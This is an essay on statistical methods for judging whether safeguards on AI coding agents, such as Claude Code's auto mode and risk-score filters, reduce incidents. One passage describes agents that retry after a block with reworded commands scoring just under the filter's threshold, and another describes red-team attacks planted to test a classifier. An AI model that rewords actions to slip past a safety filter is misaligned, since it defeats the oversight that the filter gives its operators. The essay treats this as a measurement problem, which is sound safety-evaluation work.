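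They also warn that a control can miss bias because two biases may cancel out or the data may be too sparse. For example, if 30 shops give wrong dates in each of two equal-sized groups, the ratio is 1, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.7.

How people discover the control outcome also matters. Núñez and Matthews (2025), in *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, discuss a study of statins and diabetes that used peptic ulcers as a control. Doctors usually find ulcers because of symptoms but often find diabetes by screening, so the ulcers were only a partial check on whether statin users had more tests. Likewise, if staff find bad cancellations during review but only customers report wrong dates, equal numbers of wrong dates do not rule out surveillance bias.

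### Two proxies for one hidden hazard

Identifying an effect from a single negative control outcome is difficult, as *A confounding bridge approach for double negative control inference on causal effects* (2018) notes. Proximal estimation adds a second imperfect measure of the hidden hazard. In *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* (2020), Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and Cui treat covariates as at best proxies for the real confounders and give conditions under which an analyst can still recover the effect.

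In the hidden-hazard example, one proxy might be whether customers often sent ambiguous messages before the safeguard was available. The other might be whether the developer's planning notes mention danger. Once we know whether a deployment is hazardous, three things must hold:

- The messages and the notes are unrelated to each other.
- The messages are unrelated to adoption.
- The notes are unrelated to incidents, apart from any effect through adoption.

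Suppose 60% of hazardous deployments and 20% of the others have ambiguous messages. The analyst cannot see the hazard, but can divide the unprotected deployments by their notes:

| Unprotected deployments | Number | With ambiguous messages | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes mention danger | 2,000 | 40% | 3.0% |
| Notes do not | 8,000 | 25% | 1.5% |

Between the two rows, ambiguity differs by 15 points and the incident rate by 1.5 points, so each extra point of ambiguity goes with 0.1 points of risk. Ambiguous messages occur in 44% of protected deployments and 28% of unprotected ones. Without the safeguard, the protected group's incident rate would therefore have been

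1.8% + 0.1 × (44% − 28%) = 3.4%

The group's actual rate was 1.7%, so the ratio is 0.5, which is correct. Matching on ambiguous messages alone would have given 0.85, because the messages are an imperfect measure of the hazard.

The calculation is sensitive to small flaws. If some developers adopted the safeguard because they had read the ambiguous messages, the share in the protected group might be 54% instead of 44%. That would raise the estimated rate without the safeguard to 4.4% and lower the ratio to 0.39. The estimate is also uncertain because of chance, since the slope of 0.1 is based on only 180 incidents. The 95% interval for the 3.4% is roughly 2.5% to 4.3%.

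Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith (2024), in *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data*, use language models to infer both proxies from text written before treatment. They take the proxies from two separate texts, such as nursing notes and heart scan reports, because errors in a single text would affect both. They recommend using a different model for each proxy, and they stop the analysis if the two proxies are related too strongly or too weakly to be plausible. In their experiments, estimates that passed this check had little bias. They also assume that the text records events without influencing them. Planning notes may violate this assumption, because a colleague who reads about a danger in them may fix it and so prevent an incident.

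Proxies related to adoption are usually harder to find than proxies related to outcomes, according to *Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* (2025). Huang and McCartan (2025), in *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference*, show that hidden confounding amplifies any flaw in the proxies, so the method is most sensitive to these flaws when confounding is strong, which is also when analysts most need it.

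### The default change in Claude Code

A change of default can allow a comparison that needs no proxy for the hazard. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had never set a default switched to it automatically, regardless of how dangerous their work was. This avoids the main problem with the flagged sessions from May and June, when people had chosen the mode themselves.

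Suppose the share of these accounts using auto mode rises from 30% to 80%, and the share with an incident in a month falls from 2.0% to 1.6%. (These figures are hypothetical.) If the default affected incidents only by changing the mode, and nothing else changed, the fall of 0.4 points must have come from the 50% of accounts that switched:

effect = (1.6% − 2.0%) / (80% − 30%) = −0.8 percentage points

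This is an instrumental-variable estimate, with the new default as the instrument, so it applies only to accounts that the default moved.

To get a risk ratio, the analyst has to split the incidents by mode. Suppose that, out of every 100 accounts, 1.7 were in manual mode and had an incident before the change, and 0.6 after it. The difference of 1.1 comes from the 50 accounts that switched, so their risk under manual approval was 1.1/50, or 2.2%. If the number of accounts in auto mode with an incident rose from 0.3 to 1.0, the switchers' risk in auto mode was 0.7/50, or 1.4%. The ratio of auto to manual risk is therefore 0.64. Comparing the two modes before the change would have given 1.0% for auto and 2.4% for manual, a ratio of 0.41. That ratio is lower because the people who had chosen auto mode had safer work.

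The assumption that nothing else changed is doubtful over any period in which models and software develop quickly. A difference-in-differences comparison replaces it with the assumption that the incident rates of both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new default. The estimate is

(after − before, accounts with the new default) − (after − before, comparison accounts)

The table shows how much depends on the second term. It assumes that the comparison accounts' use of auto mode stayed the same.

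| Change in comparison accounts' incident rate | Difference-in-differences | Effect on accounts that switched |
|---|---|---|
| +0.2 points | −0.6 points | −1.2 points |
| 0 | −0.4 points | −0.8 points |
| −0.2 points | −0.2 points | −0.4 points |
| −0.4 points | 0 | 0 |

Several groups could serve as the comparison, but each has drawbacks. Anthropic says nothing changed for users with a pinned default, including those whose Team administrator had set one centrally. But some people who had chosen a different default themselves may have seen a one-time prompt inviting them to switch. Enterprise, API and cloud customers stayed opt-in at first, but their work may differ from that of individual subscribers, and Anthropic planned to move them within about a month, which would leave only a few weeks of data.

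Anthropic further complicated the comparison on 7 August, a week before the new default, when it stopped charging subscribers for the extra tokens that auto mode's classifier uses. If this only persuaded more people to use auto mode, it would not bias the instrumental-variable estimate, because it would affect incidents only through use of the safeguard. But people already in auto mode could now do more work within the same limits. If that extra work added 0.1 points to the incident rate, the switch itself would have reduced the rate by 0.5 points, and the effect would be −1.0 instead of −0.8. Team accounts with a centrally set default also stopped paying, so comparing against them would remove the problem if they had used auto mode as much beforehand. Comparing against Enterprise accounts would not, because the change did not cover them. The week between the two dates offers a partial check,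 although the announcement itself may have led some people to switch early.

Changes to the models could push the estimate the other way. In July, customers who reached Claude Code through cloud platforms got Opus 4.8 as their default model and no longer had to opt in to use auto mode, according to Classmethod's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* (2026). If the "before" period began in June and the new model reduced these customers' incident rate by 0.2 points, the analyst would subtract that reduction as if it were a general trend, and the estimated effect would halve to −0.4.

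The software was also changing. In the week of 10–14 August, Anthropic (2026) turned on fork mode by default in interactive sessions, which lets Claude pass a side task to a second agent that inherits the conversation. The effect of a feature that reached both groups cancels out only if it was the same in both. A second agent may do more work, and cause more incidents, if it does not have to wait for approval.

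Analysts usually check for differing trends by comparing the groups over earlier months. Parallel trends in June and July are reassuring but do not guarantee the same in August. Park, Lipkovich and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Difference-in-Differences for Causal Learning under Confounding and Outcome Drift*, note that the parallel-trends assumption fails if a hidden factor's influence changes over time. For example, 40% of accounts with the new default and 20% of comparison accounts might work on live systems. If a new kind of attack in late August added one percentage point to the risk of such work, the first group's rate would rise by 0.4 points and the second's by 0.2. The 0.2-point difference would hide half of the benefit in the earlier example. Park and colleagues relax the assumption by using two proxies for the hidden factor, which they suggest looking for in records such as earlier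 use of unrelated features.

Even when the trends look similar, the estimated effect depends on whether we compare changes in percentage points or in proportion. Suppose the comparison group's rate falls from 1.0% to 0.9%, and the other group's rate starts at 2.0%. We could expect the other group's rate to fall by the same 0.1 points, to 1.9%, or by the same tenth, to 1.8%. The estimated reduction from the safeguard is 0.1 points larger in the first case.

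All these errors get worse when very few accounts follow the default. Oprescu and Kallus (2024) explain in *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects by Combining Weak Instruments and Observational Data* that estimates become unreliable when an instrument has little influence on uptake. The change in incidents is divided by the share of accounts the default moved, so an error of 0.1 points in that change becomes 0.2 points if the default moved 50% of accounts and 2 points if it moved only 5%.

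Researchers have already used a default in a similar way to study a coding tool. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) describes how Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago compared 24 organisations that used the agent as their default with eight similar ones that did not. The first group merged 39% more code changes, with no significant rise in how often developers soon reversed them. But with only eight comparison organisations, a modest rise in a rare problem could easily go undetected.

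### Just above and just below a filter's threshold

Many filters give each action a risk score and block it above a fixed threshold. An action that scores 0.81 is probably about as dangerous as one that scores 0.79, but only the first meets the block if the threshold is 0.8. The analyst assumes that the risk without the filter would rise smoothly through that point. The estimator is the sudden gap in incident rates:

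effect at the threshold = rate just above − rate just below

The analyst fits a trend on each side of the cutoff and measures the gap between the two trends at the cutoff. If the incident rate climbs to 2.0% as scores approach 0.8 from below and starts at 0.5% immediately above, the filter reduces the risk by 1.5 percentage points. The developer's reasons for installing the filter do not matter, because the cases on both sides come from deployments that have it.

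Agents can bias this comparison by trying again after a block, as Claude Code usually does. A reworded command might score 0.78 and go through. Persistent attempts at something dangerous would then collect just below the threshold, raise the incident rate there and make the filter look better than it is. A cluster of scores just under 0.8 suggests this is happening. Counting only the first borderline action in each session avoids the bias, provided the analyst also counts any harm later in the session.

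The result also applies only to borderline actions. A filter might prevent nearly all harm from obviously destructive commands but little at the threshold, or the reverse. And if the same score also alerts a security team, the gap measures the combined effect of the block and the alert.

Auto mode's return to manual approval after repeated blocks is a different kind of threshold, and a much less useful one. Sessions on either side of the limit of three blocks in a row are not alike, because one agent kept attempting dangerous actions and the other gave up after two. Sessions just below and at the limit of twenty blocks are more similar, but probably very rare.

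### Logging without blocking

A developer can run a filter silently, so that it records what it would have blocked but lets every action proceed. Each session then serves as its own comparison. Suppose 100,000 sessions produce 200 incidents, and the filter would have blocked the harmful action in 140 of them. If every block would have prevented the incident, 60 would remain, a risk ratio of 0.3. The developer can also use the log to count the harmless sessions the filter would have interrupted. If there were 2,000, that would be about 14 for each incident prevented.

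The ratio of 0.3 is probably too favourable, because nobody observes what the agent would have done after a block. If it found another harmful route in 30 of the 140 cases, 90 incidents would remain and the ratio would be 0.45. Silent running also misses any change in people's behaviour, such as giving an agent riskier work because a filter is on. The results cover only the deployments that took part.

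The study of planted commands used similar pairing without letting any harm occur. Pairing can also compare two versions of a classifier. Anthropic gave the safety company Apollo Research two weeks to insert synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, then strengthened its classifier. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one caught. Because both versions were tested on the same attacks, differences between users cannot explain the improvement. But the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the miss rates do not apply to ordinary traffic.

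Silent running raises an ethical problem because the filter may detect a disaster without blocking it. A developer can limit this risk by keeping the existing safeguards on and testing only the additional filter silently, or by still blocking irreversible actions. Running the filter on old logs exposes nobody to new harm, but it must be given the same information it would have had at the time.

### Random holdouts and invitations

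In a holdout, a provider turns the safeguard on for most deployments and leaves it off for a random few. Randomisation replaces every assumption about developers' reasons, and the estimator is a simple comparison of incident rates. The main obstacle is the number of deployments needed. For 80% power at a two-sided 5% level, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none, each group needs

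n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

where p₀ is the risk without the safeguard and p₁ the risk with it.

| Risk without the safeguard | Risk with it | Units per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | about 47,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | about 470,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 12,500 | about 3.5 million |

With 470,000 units in each group, the analyst expects only 47 incidents without the safeguard and about 24 with it. This sample size assumes the units are independent. If a provider randomises whole shops with 100 sessions each, and sessions in the same shop have a correlation of 0.01, it needs about twice as many sessions, or about 9,400 shops per group.

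Even common outcomes can require large trials. Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined three company experiments that gave a random subset of 4,867 developers access to an AI coding assistant. Developers using the tool completed 26% more tasks, but the standard error was about 10 percentage points, so the 95% interval ran from roughly 6% to 46%.

If forcing developers to go without protection is unacceptable, a provider can invite a random half of them to turn the safeguard on. The invitation is an instrument, and the estimate is again the change in incidents divided by the change in use. This design needs a much larger sample. If the invitation raises use from 0% to 20%, a safeguard that halves a risk of 1 in 10,000 reduces the invited group's risk by only a tenth, and each group needs about 15 million units. The invitation must contain no safety advice, because a developer might follow the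 advice without turning the safeguard on.

Participants can undermine a trial by avoiding the group they dislike. METR (2026) paid software developers to submit tasks, then randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each one. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR concluded that its estimate was probably too low and an unreliable guide to the true speedup. In a trial of approval, developers with the most dangerous agents might refuse to risk being assigned to the unprotected group. If they refuse before random assignment, the result is valid but covers only safer agents. If they leave afterwards, or add other protection without reporting it, the two groups are no longer comparable.

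Randomisation also does not correct for attackers who move from protected deployments to unprotected ones. *Causal Inference for Sequential Settings under Interference and Latent Confounding* (Paschalidis, Daskalakis and Shah, 2026) offers a method for outcomes that depend on one another, but it requires knowing which units affect which, and few analysts have that information about attackers. Randomising whole platforms or regions avoids this requirement but leaves few independent units.

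Whether it is ethical to withhold the safeguard depends on what people already know and who would be harmed. In the trial with 470,000 units per group, leaving the safeguard off would cause about 24 extra incidents if the safeguard halves the risk. That may be tolerable if the incidents are cancelled orders that a shop can reinstate, but not if they are deleted medical records. A developer's consent is not enough if the customers who would be harmed don't know about the trial.

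Providers can reduce the number of extra incidents a holdout causes in several ways. With nine protected units for every unprotected one, the holdout needs about 330,000 units instead of 470,000, and the expected number of extra incidents falls to about 17. Providers can also compare the new safeguard with the current one, so that nobody goes without protection. A provider that plans to protect everyone can move accounts over in random order across several weeks. The delay does little harm if engineers could not have switched everyone at once, and the random order provides the comparison group that the August change in Claude Code lacked.

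When evidence is weak, giving a safeguard to everyone at once can be riskier than giving it to only some people. If the safeguard replaces human review and turns out to be worse, a universal rollout exposes more people to harm and leaves nobody to compare them with.

### What the logs should record

Matching will remain the only option for many small providers, and they could make it more credible by recording four more things about each deployment.

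| Field | What to record | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Activation dates | When each safeguard went on or off, and whether a default, an administrator or the developer changed it | Follow-up that starts at different times; defaults mistaken for choices |
| Stated reason | A choice from a short list, such as a near miss, new permissions, company policy or delays | Private judgements of danger |
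| Other safeguards | Backups, isolated environments, other filters and human checks outside the agent | General caution credited to one safeguard |
| Prior incidents | Date, type, severity and means of discovery, including failures in testing | Adoption prompted by an incident |

The activation date should come from the setting in force, not from a configuration file. Classmethod notes that since the July update, Claude Code no longer reads auto mode settings from a repository's local settings file, so an analyst who relied on that file could record a configuration that had no effect.

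Developers should give their reason when they change the setting, because after an incident they may remember their earlier caution differently. Even a reason given at the time may be careless or chosen to please the compliance department. A provider could check a sample of these reasons by interviewing developers, without telling the interviewer which deployments had incidents.

Every developer should answer the same questions at set-up and at regular intervals, whether or not the safeguard is on. The questions should cover what has gone wrong so far, how likely the developer thinks a serious incident is, and why they chose the current setting. If only developers who turn the safeguard on answer them, a near miss, for example, will appear in the log only for protected deployments, and the analyst will have no unprotected deployments with the same entry to match them with.
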